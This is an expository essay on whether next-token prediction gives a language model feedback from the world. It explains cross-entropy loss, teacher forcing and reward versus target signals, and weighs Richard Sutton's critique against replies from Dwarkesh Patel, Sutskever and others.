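# Whether a language model's training loss is feedback from the world or a comparison with fixed text

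## What a training loss is and what would count as a consequence

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Developers build one in stages. In the first and by far the largest, pretraining, the network learns to predict each token in an enormous collection of existing text from the tokens before it. The training loss measures how far each prediction was from the actual token, and training adjusts the network's weights (its internal numerical settings) to reduce the loss.

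People who agree on all of that still disagree about whether the loss is feedback from the world. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, the study of learning by acting and seeing what happens, argues that it is not, because nothing the model predicts changes what comes next. Others reply that human text already records people acting and seeing what happened. Much of the disagreement depends on what happens between one token and the next.

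### Predicting the next token

Rohit Patel (2025), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, works through the loss on the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", treating each word as one token. The training program gives the model "The quick brown fox". The model produces a score for every token in its vocabulary, 32,000 of them in Patel's example, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The program then looks up the probability that the model gave to "jumps", because "jumps" is the word in the text, and computes

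loss = −ln p(actual token)

If the model gave the correct word, "jumps", a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61. At 0.5 it is 0.69. The loss is zero when the probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability nears zero. A model that spread its probability evenly over all 32,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.37.

The probabilities of the other 31,999 tokens drop out of the formula. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) explains that the correct answer is a "one-hot" list, with a 1 for the actual next token and a 0 for every other, so the other tokens' terms in the sum are all zero. Those tokens affect the loss only because all the probabilities must add up to 1, so raising the probability of "ran" means lowering that of at least one other token.

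The program then moves on by one word. Even if the model favoured "ran" after "fox", the next input is "The quick brown fox jumps" and the next right answer is "over". As Jurafsky and Martin write, "we ignore what the model predicted". This practice is called teacher forcing, and *Soft Teacher Forcing* (Fahes, Schmid and Arnab, 2026) traces it to work on neural networks from the 1980s.

In practice, the program gives the model a whole passage at once rather than one word at a time, and a mask inside the network stops each position from drawing on later tokens. Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, reproduces the relevant lines from nanoGPT, a small open-source program for training such models. The program passes the model a list of input tokens and a list of targets, which contains the same text shifted along by one place. Both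 lists exist before the model has computed anything. The program compares each output with the targets, which come from a fixed corpus of text that developers gathered before training began. Krishnamurthy puts the usual size of the corpus at between 1 and 20 trillion tokens of news, blog posts, encyclopedia pages and similar text.

Fahes and colleagues point out that teacher forcing lets the program process all positions in parallel, which saves time. The program can compute the loss at the fifth word and the nine-hundredth word together only if the model's prediction at the fifth doesn't change its input at the nine-hundredth. Methods that feed a model's outputs back into it lose this advantage. The ones Fahes and colleagues examine need a separate pass through the network for each output they feed back, one after another.

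What the loss does to the model is also simple, at least at the output end. The gradient of the loss says, for each score, how fast the loss would rise if that score went up a little. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026) gives a short derivation. The loss equals minus the score of the actual token, plus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the scores. Differentiate with respect to any one score, and the second term yields that token's probability, while the first yields −1 for the actual token and 0 for the rest. So

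gradient on the scores = predicted probabilities − one-hot target

Jurafsky and Martin give an example with a vocabulary of four tokens. After "So long and thanks for", their model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. If the text continues with "all", the gradients for the four scores are −0.56, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Training moves each score in the opposite direction to its gradient, so the score of "all" goes up and the other three go down, with "the" dropping most because it was the most likely wrong guess. If the text continued with "the" instead, the gradients would be 0.44, −0.67, 0.15 and 0.08. The calculation uses only the model's probabilities and the identity of the next token, which is already in the training text.

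### The loss responds to the prediction and the text does not

A language model's predictions during pretraining have no consequences in the sense that matters for Sutton's argument, even though the loss always depends on what the model predicts.

Suppose two models are given "The quick brown fox", and one assigns "jumps" a probability of 0.2 and the other 0.5. Their losses are 1.61 and 0.69. The gradients on the score for "jumps" are −0.8 and −0.5, so the first model's weights get a larger update, which affects its later predictions. The prediction therefore has a lasting effect on the model, but it doesn't change the text. Both models are next given "The quick brown fox jumps", and the rest of the sentence is the same for both. Here, a consequence is an observation or reward that would have been different had the learner acted differently, and a model's only act in pretraining is its prediction.

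The same network behaves differently when it generates text. It picks a token from its probabilities, appends it to the text, and predicts again from the longer text. If it picks "ran", it reads "ran" next, and everything afterwards has to follow from a fox that ran. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) contrasts training, which checks the model's predictions on real prefixes (the text up to a given point), with testing, which lets the finished model run on its own prefixes and checks only the final token. A model can therefore finish pretraining without ever reading what follows from its own mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch between training and generation exposure bias.

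### Acting and getting something back

Reinforcement learning starts from a loop. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, set it out formally. At each step the learner observes a state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that says how good the action or its result was. The environment then moves to a new state, which it draws from a probability distribution

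P(next state | state, action)

and the loop begins again. The environment is whatever receives the learner's actions and determines what it observes next. It might be a room, a board game or a piece of software.

Suppose a small robot with a low battery reaches a fork in a corridor. If it turns left, its camera shows a charging dock, the contacts touch and it receives a reward of 1. If it turns right, its camera shows a blank wall and it receives 0. The image and the reward are both consequences of the turn, because each would have been different if the robot had turned the other way. From the 0 alone, though, the robot can't learn that there is a dock on the left, or even that left would have been better. It can find out only by going left another time.

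If somebody had given the robot the correct answer, "left", it would not have needed a second try. A signal that gives the right output is a target, whereas a reward only rates the learner's output. The one-hot list in next-token prediction is a target. *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (2020) makes a similar distinction in human teaching signals between evaluative feedback, such as "good" or "wrong", and corrective feedback, which also tells the learner the correct action. Rewards give less information than targets but have a practical advantage, because it is usually easier to tell whether an output is good than to produce a good one (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, *Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026).

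We can write pretraining in the notation of the loop, with the prefix as the state, the model's guess as the action, and the prefix plus one more token as the next state. The next state is then the same for every action, so we can remove the action from the formula above without making it less accurate. Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish next-token prediction, which trains on existing data, from reinforcement learning, in which the learner generates its data as it goes.

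This account of pretraining does not hold for all the training a language model gets before release. Jurafsky and Martin describe two further stages. In instruction tuning, the model learns from a corpus of instructions with good responses. The loss is the same, and Rohit Patel says this stage differs from pretraining only in that the dataset is much smaller and of higher quality. The last stage, preference alignment, uses a different kind of signal. People compare two possible continuations and mark the better one, and developers then use reinforcement learning or a related method to make the preferred kind more likely. Often they first train a second network, a reward model, to predict which answer people would choose, and use its score as the reward for answers the language model has written itself. In another version, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the reward comes from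 an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right.

### Three questions to ask of any training signal

The mechanics suggest three things worth knowing about a signal, whatever its name.

1. Influence: would the learner's next input have differed had it acted differently?
2. Form: does the signal state the right output, or only rate the output that the learner gave?
3. Source: what fixed the standard? It may have been a writer, a judge, a program or a physical process.

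For pretraining on a fixed corpus, the answers are no, a target, and a writer. The writer may well have been reporting on the world, and the reply to Sutton depends on this. For the robot at the fork, the answers are yes, a reward, and a physical process. Other cases mix these answers, so the single question "loss or reward?" can't replace all three.

One criterion is whether the learner's behaviour influences the signal. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) distinguishes a demonstration from a correction. In a demonstration, a person shows the robot a good route, which does not depend on anything the robot did. In a correction, the person watches the robot turn right and then says "left". The same person supplies both signals, and both give the right output, but only the correction depends on what the robot did, since the person would not have said "left" if the robot had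 turned left.

Scheduled sampling, a variation on teacher forcing, sometimes replaces a real earlier token in the input with one that the model generated, but keeps the stored text as the target. The model may now read "The quick brown fox ran" and still have to predict "over". This counts as influence under the first question, since a different guess would have changed the input. The influence is limited, though, because nothing outside the training program has responded to "ran". Scheduled sampling also seems to improve the model little. When Fahes and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on worked solutions to mathematics problems, it raised accuracy on one set of school-level problems from 44.7 to 46.4 percent, and the differences on three other sets were within the noise.

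The form of feedback varies just as freely. On the same occasion, the same person watching the robot turn right can say "wrong", which is a reward, or "left", which is a target. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sorts human feedback along nine dimensions, only one of which is whether the feedback instructs or evaluates.

The robot can receive its 1 from the dock's contacts or from a bystander who presses a button marked "good". The learning algorithm gets the same number either way. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses the source to distinguish an observer's evaluation from the environment's own reward. The source matters in practice because a bystander can misjudge what the robot did, or favor robots that only look busy near the dock, and the robot can then receive a 1 without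 charging its battery.

This is why calling the signal a "loss" or a "reward" does little to settle whether it is feedback from the world. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) shows that the ordinary pretraining loss can be rewritten as a reward given only for the token in the dataset. The algebra is sound, but changing the notation does not turn the corpus into an environment. The formula averages over every token the model might have picked without sending any of them out into the world, and the dataset still determines which token is rewarded.

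Conversely, a training loss can use a target that depends on an action. The robot could predict, before it turns, what its camera will show, and be trained with −ln p on the image that then arrives. This is a loss with a target, and it uses the same formula that scored "jumps", but the image would have been different if the robot had turned the other way.

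## Sutton's argument that predicting text gives no feedback from the world

Sutton made his case at length in September 2025, in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*. (Dwarkesh Patel is a podcaster, not the Rohit Patel of the fox example.) Patel defended language models for much of the conversation, so Sutton had to explain what he thinks is wrong with them several times, in different words.

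Sutton starts from what he calls the experiential paradigm, in which an agent repeatedly senses, acts and receives a reward throughout its life. The agent learns from this stream of experience. Its knowledge is also about the stream, such as what will happen if it takes a certain action or which events follow which others, so it can check that knowledge against what happens next. Sutton says language models learn instead from examples of a situation and what a person did in it.

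Sutton gives four reasons why such examples carry no feedback from the world. He sometimes gives more than one in the same answer, but a reader can accept one without the others.

### Predictions do not influence the tokens that arrive

When Sutton said that language models have no goals, Patel answered that they have one, next-token prediction. Sutton didn't accept that as a goal, because predicting a token doesn't change anything outside the model: "Tokens come at you, and if you predict them, you don't influence them." Patel conceded that it isn't a goal about the external world.

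Sutton is right that a model pretraining on a fixed corpus has no influence on the text it predicts, but it's less clear how much follows from this. An astronomer who predicts an eclipse has no influence on the moon, yet the eclipse still shows whether the prediction was accurate. Sutton's own account of experience allows for this, since it includes knowledge of which events follow which, with no action involved. So a lack of influence isn't enough to show that a signal carries no information from the world.

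A learner that predicts fixed text does lose the chance to check something it is unsure of. The robot at the fork can go left and look. A model that gives "jumps" and "ran" equal probability gets whatever comes next in the corpus and cannot choose the sentence that would help it most.

Patel also suggested that next-token prediction is a kind of reinforcement learning with a very short horizon, in which the model guesses one token and is scored on that guess. Calling it reinforcement learning doesn't give the model's guesses any influence on the text, just as rewriting the loss as a reward didn't.

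Patel brought up language models that had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad after developers trained them further by reinforcement learning. Sutton granted that such a system can have the goal of finding a proof, but he thought mathematics was a special case, closer to planning with known rules, whereas "the empirical world has to be learned". This is still a large concession, because it means that, on his own account, a network that began by predicting text can end up with a goal.

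### The next token is what to say, not what the world does in return

Patel asked whether next-token prediction isn't literally a prediction about what comes next, followed by an update based on the surprise. Sutton said it was the wrong kind of "next". He argued that the next token is what the model should say, which is an action, and that the model never predicts how the world will respond to it.

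Sutton's argument is fair as a description of a chatbot. If someone asks a chatbot about a cough and it recommends hot tea, its action is that reply, which doesn't say how the cough will be the next morning.

Sutton's argument describes pretraining too narrowly. The training program computes the loss on every token in the corpus, whoever wrote it. In a forum thread, one person might recommend tea for a cough, and another might reply a day later that the cough is worse. The model has to predict both "tea", which is advice, and "worse", which reports the result of following it. The loss is computed the same way for both. A model trained on many such threads has learned something about replies as well as advice, and Patel pointed out that you can ask a model what a user is likely to say next and get a prediction. Sutton agreed that the model would answer, but denied that this was a prediction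 "in the substantive sense", because the model would not change if the user then said something different. That objection is about what happens after release, so it doesn't answer the point about the forum thread.

Sutton and Patel had the same disagreement about world models. Patel thought a network would need one to imitate the whole internet. Sutton replied that people have a model of the world and language models mimic people. In his sense, a world model predicts what will happen, and predicting what a person would say is no substitute. About a week later, in the essay *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel called the choice between "world model" and "model of humans" largely semantic. He cared whether the model, under either name, helps a system start learning from ground truth, meaning checks against what is actually true. He also complained that if the term can't be used for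 any text-trained model, however capable, then it describes how a model is built rather than what it can do.

Patel seems about half right, because the dispute is partly over a word. But Sutton's definition also contains a test that doesn't depend on how the system was trained. The system predicts the result of a given action, then someone carries out the action and compares the result with the prediction. Sutton assumes the outcome of this test, which isn't known in advance. A text-trained model might pass on how long to boil an egg and fail on how a particular oven behaves.

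Patel does not address the cases where a model of humans differs from a model of the world, which are the cases where people are wrong. If most writers repeat a mistake, the model gets a lower loss by repeating it too. Training on the fixed corpus penalises the mistake only if someone has written down the correction.

### Without a goal there is no right answer, and nothing for a prior to be about

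Patel mainly proposed that pretraining gives a model a good prior, meaning a set of reasonable initial guesses, and that developers can then train the model on experience. Sutton rejected even this proposal.

Sutton argued that a prior is an initial belief about the truth, so there has to be some truth for it to be about. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that gets reward, so a person can give the agent a hint about which action that is, and the agent can check the hint. An agent that models the world can also check its predictions against what happens. In his view, a language model talking to somebody has neither kind of truth. Without a goal there is no right thing to say, so there is no ground truth, and what the model has learned can't be prior knowledge of anything.

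One could object that pretraining does define a right answer, "jumps". Sutton would presumably reply that "jumps" is only what somebody wrote, which is a standard for imitation. A weaker spot in the argument is its assumption that the truth a prior is about must be available in the same stage of training that produced the prior. People don't normally require this. A student who reads a chemistry textbook before entering a laboratory already has beliefs about chemicals, which experiments will later test.

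Developers have used reinforcement learning to train models to solve Olympiad problems and write whole working applications, tasks whose results can be checked against ground truth. Patel's essay argues that they couldn't have done this from scratch. Simple arithmetic supports this. A network with random weights and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would produce a particular ten-token answer about once in 10^45 attempts, so its reward would be zero every time and it would have nothing to learn from. Pretraining raises the odds until some attempts succeed. Once the model receives rewards, its initial guesses meet Sutton's own condition, because they can now be checked against something.

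When pressed on why anyone would need to start over, Sutton said that starting from human knowledge doesn't have to be bad, but that in practice it always has been, because researchers become attached to the knowledge and neglect the methods that scale. This is the theme of *The Bitter Lesson*, his 2019 essay on the history of the field. He said he was speculating about the psychology. It may be good history, but it's a generalisation about researchers and doesn't support the claim that a text-trained prior is about nothing. He put the matter more mildly in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), an interview with him and his former student, where he said that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends". Javed had no objection to any amount of pretraining as long as learning continues afterwards.

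Patel also concedes that he expects someone to eventually find a method that needs no human data to start with and beats the systems that do, as AlphaZero beat AlphaGo at Go. But he doesn't think this makes human data a dead end in the meantime. He compares Sutton's position to telling someone who is pasteurising milk to stop boiling it because the customers will want it cold.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a regular commentary on AI, was less patient in his post on the interview. He thought Sutton had a reasonable hypothesis, that an architecture which keeps learning from the real world might work better, but the rest of the argument seemed to him to depend on using words in unusual senses. He saw it as a form of essentialism, in which language models can never do one thing because they lack another, even when someone points to a model that does the first and often has the second. He found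 it absurd to conclude, among other things, that language models have no goals and that feedback from digital systems doesn't count.

Mowshowitz has a point about goals, at least for the models people now use. If finding a proof is a goal, then a language model trained to find proofs has one, and Sutton can't deny goals to language models in general. The objection about digital feedback fails, because although Sutton dismissed mathematics in the interview, he has counted running code and formal proof checkers as sources of experience in his published work.

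### A deployed model does not change when surprised

The last of the four claims is about what happens after training. Sutton told Patel that if a user says something unexpected, the model will not be surprised and will not make any changes. Patel replied that models do adjust within a conversation, and gave the example of a model working on a mathematics problem that writes that it has taken the wrong approach and starts again.

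They were talking about different things. A model's weights usually stay fixed after release. Its context, the text it is given, grows with every message and changes what it says next. When the conversation ends, the context is discarded and the weights are unchanged. Sutton wants the weights to change. Yet a footnote in Silver and Sutton's *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) defines reinforcement learning so that an agent may adapt by any means, and gives adapting in context to feedback from the environment as an example. By that definition, a model that reads an error message and fixes its program is learning from experience, though only until the conversation ends.

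Even taken strictly, as a claim about weights, Sutton's point that surprises don't change a language model doesn't distinguish text prediction from other kinds of training, because developers choose whether to freeze the weights at deployment. If they froze a chess program that had learned entirely by playing, a surprising move wouldn't change it either. And if a language model kept training on each new message with the ordinary next-token loss, every surprising message would change its weights.

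The decision has technical reasons. Patel had heard from researchers that the most naive approach of fine-tuning a model on everything it observes works badly in practice. Javed explained to Sequoia Capital that updating a whole network on a single new example damages much of what it had learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The coding company Cursor avoids this by collecting data from many users of its autocomplete model and updating the weights on a large batch. Javed accepted that as continual learning, but an inefficient kind, because a person who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with everyone else's data.

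### Whose actions the data follow

Patel questioned Sutton's own position by asking how an agent could learn from rewards, each a single number, the enormous amount a new employee learns about clients and colleagues. His essay argues that a model judged only on its final result learns about one bit of information from an episode that may run to tens of thousands of tokens.

Sutton answered that an agent doesn't learn only from reward. He described an agent with four parts: a policy that chooses actions, a value function that estimates how well things are going, a perception component that works out what situation the agent is in, and a transition model that predicts what will happen if the agent takes a given action. He said the transition model is "not learned from reward." The agent learns it by acting and observing what happens, using everything it senses, of which reward is a small but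 crucial part.

Sutton thinks an agent gets most of its knowledge of the world by predicting and then comparing the prediction with what arrives. The robot that predicts its camera image before it turns is doing this, and it may well use the formula −ln p. So he can't be objecting to prediction, or to a loss with a target. The robot made the turn itself, whereas a language model reads about actions after other people have chosen them for their own reasons.

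Javed gave Sequoia Capital an example of why this might matter. If he moved his mouth, tongue and vocal cords exactly as Sutton does to say "Paris", he said, a very different sound would come out. Even a perfect record of Sutton's muscle movements would therefore teach Javed the wrong movements. He has to make sounds with his own mouth and listen to them.

This argument is convincing for bodily movement but less so for text, because the letters of "Paris" are the same whoever types them. A child who hears the word isn't given the target muscle movements for saying it, while a language model is given the exact token it should produce. Sutton relies heavily on the examples of the child and of squirrels, which learn without schooling. He says no animal learns by supervised learning, that is, from examples of the right output. Patel countered with the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's account of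 seal hunting in the Arctic, which has so many steps that nobody could reason it out alone, so the young have to imitate their elders. Sutton agreed with the account but called imitation a small thing on top of trial and error. He may be right about squirrels, but that would show only that animals can learn without targets for their movements, not how much a system can learn when it does have targets.

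Records of other people's actions have a different limit, since they cover only what those people did. A robot that trains on another robot's log can learn about the dock on the left if the other robot once went left. Otherwise, the log has no information about that corridor, and rereading it won't help. Similarly, a corpus may contain thousands of replies to advice about coughs but none to the advice this model is about to give this user.

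### Human data and grounded rewards

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (April 2025) makes the positive case for learning from experience. Sutton wrote it with David Silver, another former student, who worked on AlphaGo. They say that imitation is enough to reproduce many human abilities to a competent standard, but they doubt that it can go much further by itself. One reason they give is that developers have used up, or will soon use up, most of the human data good enough to improve a strong model. The other is that no existing data contain the theorems and technologies that nobody has yet thought of.

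Silver and Sutton also consider an agent that learned to reason from the human thought of earlier periods. Five thousand years ago it might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, a thousand years ago in terms of God, and three hundred years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People got beyond each of these by making hypotheses and running experiments. Silver and Sutton conclude that an agent that can't do so becomes an "echo chamber" of existing knowledge. Patel, summarizing Sutton's side in an essay, writes that a language model trained on the data of 1900 could not have come up with relativity.

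The example of 1900 supports Sutton's argument less than it seems to, because physicists had already published the strongest evidence against the old theory. In 1887 Michelson and Morley had failed to detect any motion of the earth through the ether. If a model trained on that literature missed relativity, its reasoning would be at least partly at fault. The older examples support the argument better, since nobody five thousand years ago had written down the observations that would have corrected the mistaken beliefs of the time.

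Their main example of the alternative is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for formal mathematics. It began with about a hundred thousand proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by reinforcement learning against a program that checks proofs. This supports the case for learning from experience, but AlphaProof also started from a human prior and then trained on ground truth. Patel proposed that same approach to Sutton five months later, and Sutton rejected it.

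Developers of language models often use rewards based on what Silver and Sutton call human prejudgement, in which an expert judges whether the model's output is good before anyone has acted on it. Silver and Sutton want grounded rewards, which come from the environment. A health assistant could get its reward from the user's resting heart rate and hours of sleep, and an agent meant to slow global warming could get its reward from measurements of carbon dioxide.

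A grounded reward can still come from a person. Suppose an assistant proposes a cake recipe. An expert who scores the recipe after reading it is prejudging it, while someone who bakes the cake, eats it and rates its taste is reporting a consequence. The assistant influences both scores, since a different recipe would have changed them. But the expert's score comes from expectations about cakes, whereas the taster's comes partly from an actual cake. If the expert wrongly thinks that olive oil ruins a sponge, the assistant will never learn otherwise from the expert's scores. This is the limit Silver and Sutton have in mind when they argue that an agent can't discover a strategy that its raters underrate.

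So influence alone, which pretraining lacks, isn't all that Sutton is asking for. Training on expert ratings has it, and he is still dissatisfied.

### Variation, evaluation and selective retention

In the speech *AI Creativity and Discovery*, posted on May 31, 2026, Sutton approached the problem differently. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* (2026), he described discovery as a process in which a system produces different options, tests them, and keeps the ones that work. Evolution, the scientific method, and reinforcement learning all follow this process.

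Generative models can produce variation, but Sutton argues that they lack evaluation. A model asked for ten endings to a story will produce ten, but if one is both new and excellent, nothing in the model detects this, and the novelty "flickers away and is lost". He quoted an old referee's joke about a paper whose good parts are not novel and whose novel parts are not good.

The gradient of the training loss illustrates Sutton's point. If the next word in the text is "jumps" but "ran" would have made a better sentence, training pushes "ran" down as hard as it would an equally probable piece of nonsense. Pretraining computes a loss for every token, but each loss measures only agreement with the text, so it cannot favour an improvement on the text.

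Sutton then listed systems that he does think are capable of "true creativity and true discovery", among them AlphaGo, AlphaProof and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Each adds a way to evaluate its output, such as checking a proof or running a program's tests. He also allowed that a person can do the evaluating, for instance by picking the best of several generated images.

Claude Code is the most informative entry on that list because it contains a language model. It is also a possible counterexample to Sutton's complaint about frozen weights. When a coding agent finds a version that passes the tests, it keeps that version in the project's files, which is a kind of selective retention that requires no change in the weights. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is also on the list, but its inclusion is harder to explain because it learned from structures that laboratories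 had already measured. That looks a lot like supervised learning from known answers.

The Decoder interprets the speech as a criticism of "ordinary" generative AI, meaning models that don't evaluate their own output as they run. This criticism is narrower than the one in the interview and easier to defend, but it doesn't cover many of the systems people were using by 2026.

Sutton also argues in the speech that a network's only source of variation is the random weights it starts with. Developers adjust these weights by backpropagation, which works backwards from the loss to find how each weight contributed to it. Backpropagation only moves weights in directions that reduce the loss, so in his view it introduces nothing new. He told Sequoia Capital that training gradually uses up the initial variety and the network becomes less able to learn. His group's remedy, continual backprop, adds new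 units with random weights throughout training and uses ordinary backpropagation to test whether they are useful.

Picking tokens at random from a model's probabilities gives varied outputs however rigid its weights have become. A network that learns from reward by backpropagation also starts with random weights and can lose its variety in the same way, so this part of the speech is a criticism of deep learning in general and has no bearing on where the training signal comes from.

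### Oak Lab and the big world hypothesis

On July 13, 2026, Sutton and Javed announced that they were leaving Keen Technologies, John Carmack's AI company, to found Oak Lab. Sutton said in the announcement that "intelligence is created and maintained from run-time experience" (quoted in BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, 2026). The lab's methods learn from a stream of data one step at a time, without storing or replaying any of it. Its long-term aim is a trillion-parameter agent that learns and plans on 20 watts.

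The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack to build his own AI* (2026) describes the lab's first research post. Standard training methods spread the correction for each error over all of a network's weights, so the network learns noise along with the pattern. Sutton and Javed's method gives more credit to inputs that predict something, and in their tests it learned the pattern where the standard method failed. A system that learns from raw experience needs this more than one that learns from a cleaned-up corpus, but the method would work for either.

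The reason they give for learning at run time is the big world hypothesis, which Javed and Sutton set out in a 2024 paper. It holds that the world is massively more complex than any agent. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that this is obvious because the world contains many other agents. No agent can therefore store an accurate account of the whole world. It has to approximate severely, and it does best if its approximation fits the part of the world it happens to be in, which it can only learn about by being there. In the 2025 interview, Sutton again used the example of a new employee, saying that nobody can put one particular client's likes and dislikes into a model in advance.

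Javed and Sutton think bigger computers won't close the gap. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that more computing power also lets an agent sense the world in finer detail, so there is more to take in. Javed adds that the two largest systems in the world could never fully model each other, since they would be equally complex. The paper contrasts this view with a rival idea, the platonic representation hypothesis. If that hypothesis is right, training in rich enough simulated worlds could converge on whatever underlies the real one, and an agent might then cope with reality straight away.

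Sutton called synthetic data "a big mistake" because any program that generates data is a tiny world compared with the real one. His interviewer objected that several self-driving car companies had trained mostly in simulation and done well. Javed answered that engineers had built the simulator, put the result on the road, seen where it failed and repaired the simulator, probably several times. The feedback from the world therefore went to the engineers. He would prefer the agent to get that feedback directly, and to build and correct its own simulator.

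This is a better argument than the claim that synthetic data are wrong, and it is more consistent with Sutton's position a year earlier, when he and Silver counted measurements from a materials simulator as grounded rewards. It also applies almost unchanged to a text corpus, because the people who wrote the text acted, saw what happened and corrected themselves, while the model gets what they wrote down.

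The big world hypothesis is a good reason to want models to keep learning after release, and Patel largely agrees with Sutton about that. It is a much weaker reason to think that the text gathered beforehand contained no information from the world, because a very incomplete account of the world can still be informative.

At a conference in Shanghai on July 19, Sutton said that he keeps the word "model" for the transition model, which should answer questions such as "If I take this job, will I be happy?", as Hu Hanyan reports in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿* (2026). A language model can already answer that question from what many people have written about taking jobs. Sutton instead wants an agent that takes the job, finds out, and answers differently the next time. He admitted in the same talk that nobody can build his design for such an agent yet.

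## Human text as a record of actions and their outcomes

The forum thread about the cough illustrates the usual reply to Sutton, that text records what people did and what happened when they did it. This reply works best for text in which someone acts several times in a row and writes down each result, as people often do when asking for help with a bug.

### A debugging thread

Suppose a programmer writes a short Python script to add up the scores in a file. It crashes, so she posts the script and the error on a forum, and keeps posting while she tries to fix it.

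| Text in the thread | What it reports |
|---|---|
| I changed line 4 to `total += int(row[1])` and ran it again. | Her action |
| `ValueError: invalid literal for int() with base 10: '7.5'` | What the machine did |
| OK, I used `float` instead of `int`. | Her action |
| `212.5` | What the machine did |

She described her actions in her own words, but she pasted in the error message and the 212.5 from the Python interpreter, the program that runs the script. If she had used `float` straight away, the interpreter would have printed 212.5 the first time and the thread would contain no ValueError. The error message is therefore a consequence in the strict sense, but of her action and not of anything the model did.

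Nobody labels the tokens for the model, and the same loss applies to all of them. The probability of the whole thread is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Write h for her first post, a₁ and a₂ for the two edits, and o₁ and o₂ for the two results. The loss on the rest of the thread is then

loss = [−ln p(a₁ | h) − ln p(a₂ | h, a₁, o₁)] + [−ln p(o₁ | h, a₁) − ln p(o₂ | h, a₁, o₁, a₂)]

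The first bracket covers the action tokens. To make it smaller, the model has to predict what a programmer would do in each situation, which is imitation learning. The second bracket covers the outcome tokens, and to shrink it the model has to predict what the interpreter will do after a given edit.

Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, sets out the same split for any learner that acts and observes. For a single step, with h for the history so far and g for the task,

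p(action, next observation | h, g) = p(action | h, g) × p(next observation | h, action, g)

The first factor is a policy. The second describes how the environment responds to an action, which Sutton calls a transition model. Zhu points out that if actions and observations appear as one sequence of tokens, the ordinary next-token loss trains both factors in the same network.

Suppose the model gives the whole first edit a probability of 0.5 and the error message after it a probability of 0.1. The edit adds 0.69 to the loss and the message adds 2.30, so the model can reduce its loss more by learning about the interpreter than by learning about the programmer. It could learn that `int` rejects text with a decimal point and that the message quotes the rejected text. But the programmer didn't post the file, so the model can't predict from the thread that the text would be 7.5, and some of the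 loss will remain however good the model gets.

People often report a result before the action that produced it, as in "It finally prints 212.5. The problem was `int`." With this order, the model predicts the outcome from the history alone, and then predicts the action given that outcome. Zhu calls this second prediction inverse dynamics. The same loss also gives the model practice in diagnosis.

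### What the person wrote and what happened

Sutton objects that text models predict what a person would say rather than what will happen. Once the programmer has decided to paste the error message, the two predictions are the same, because her text is whatever the interpreter printed. Knowing how Python works helps predict that text, but knowing her habits and opinions doesn't.

Most reports of outcomes fall somewhere between a pasted error message and pure opinion. When someone writes that a cough is "worse", the word depends on both the cough and the writer, since a more stoical person might have written "about the same". The model has to account for both influences to predict the word, and the loss doesn't separate them.

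The thread changes one of the three answers given earlier for pretraining. The model still doesn't influence the text, and the signal is still a target, but the standard no longer comes only from a writer. The interpreter determined these tokens, and the writer passed them on. So Sutton is wrong if he means that nothing in the training signal depends on how the world responds to actions.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind* argues that ChatGPT can learn causal reasoning without having acted during training. The commenter describes the training data as containing units of information, decision, action and outcome, which ChatGPT can learn from by imitating them.

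### Sutskever on the reality behind the text

Ilya Sutskever gave the best-known statement of the view in 2023, when he was chief scientist of OpenAI. He told Patel that predicting the next token well means "you understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". He argued that a model has to work out what in the world produces the statistics of text in order to compress them.

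The reality Sutskever went on to describe was people, with their thoughts, feelings and ideas, although people often quote his remark as a claim about the physical world. Patel had asked whether a model that imitates people could ever surpass them. Sutskever replied that a good enough model could extrapolate from ordinary people to predict what someone with far greater insight would do, even if no such person exists. Sutton could accept much of this and still call the result a model of people. The debugging thread serves Sutskever's purpose better than his own example does, because it involves an interpreter, which isn't a person.

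His claim also applies only to a model that predicts very well, and training may not produce one. Benjamin Spiegel argues in *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (The Gradient, 2025) that it often won't, because training keeps only what helps predict the next token. If a rule is easier to learn than a model of the world and predicts as well, he expects training to find the rule. In his example, a person rejects the sentence "The fridge is in the apple" because fridges are bigger than apples. A model could reject it using a special grammar rule that lets apples be in fridges but never the reverse, and it could learn enormous numbers of such rules from an enormous corpus.

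In the same way, a model could learn that "ValueError" often follows `int` in forum posts without learning what `int` does. It would do well on common bugs but badly on a script unlike any that people had posted. This worry is reasonable, but it applies to any learner that trains by prediction, including a robot that predicts its own camera images. The robot, however, can test its predictions by acting.

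By November 2025 Sutskever was more cautious. He told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that pretraining data are "like the whole world as projected by people onto text", and he counted the amount of data as a main strength. But he also said that the resulting models generalise dramatically worse than people. He said that a fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data and knows much less, but knows it more deeply and doesn't make the mistakes that models make. He added that when a model makes a mistake, it is hard to tell whether the pretraining data happened to give that point too little support.

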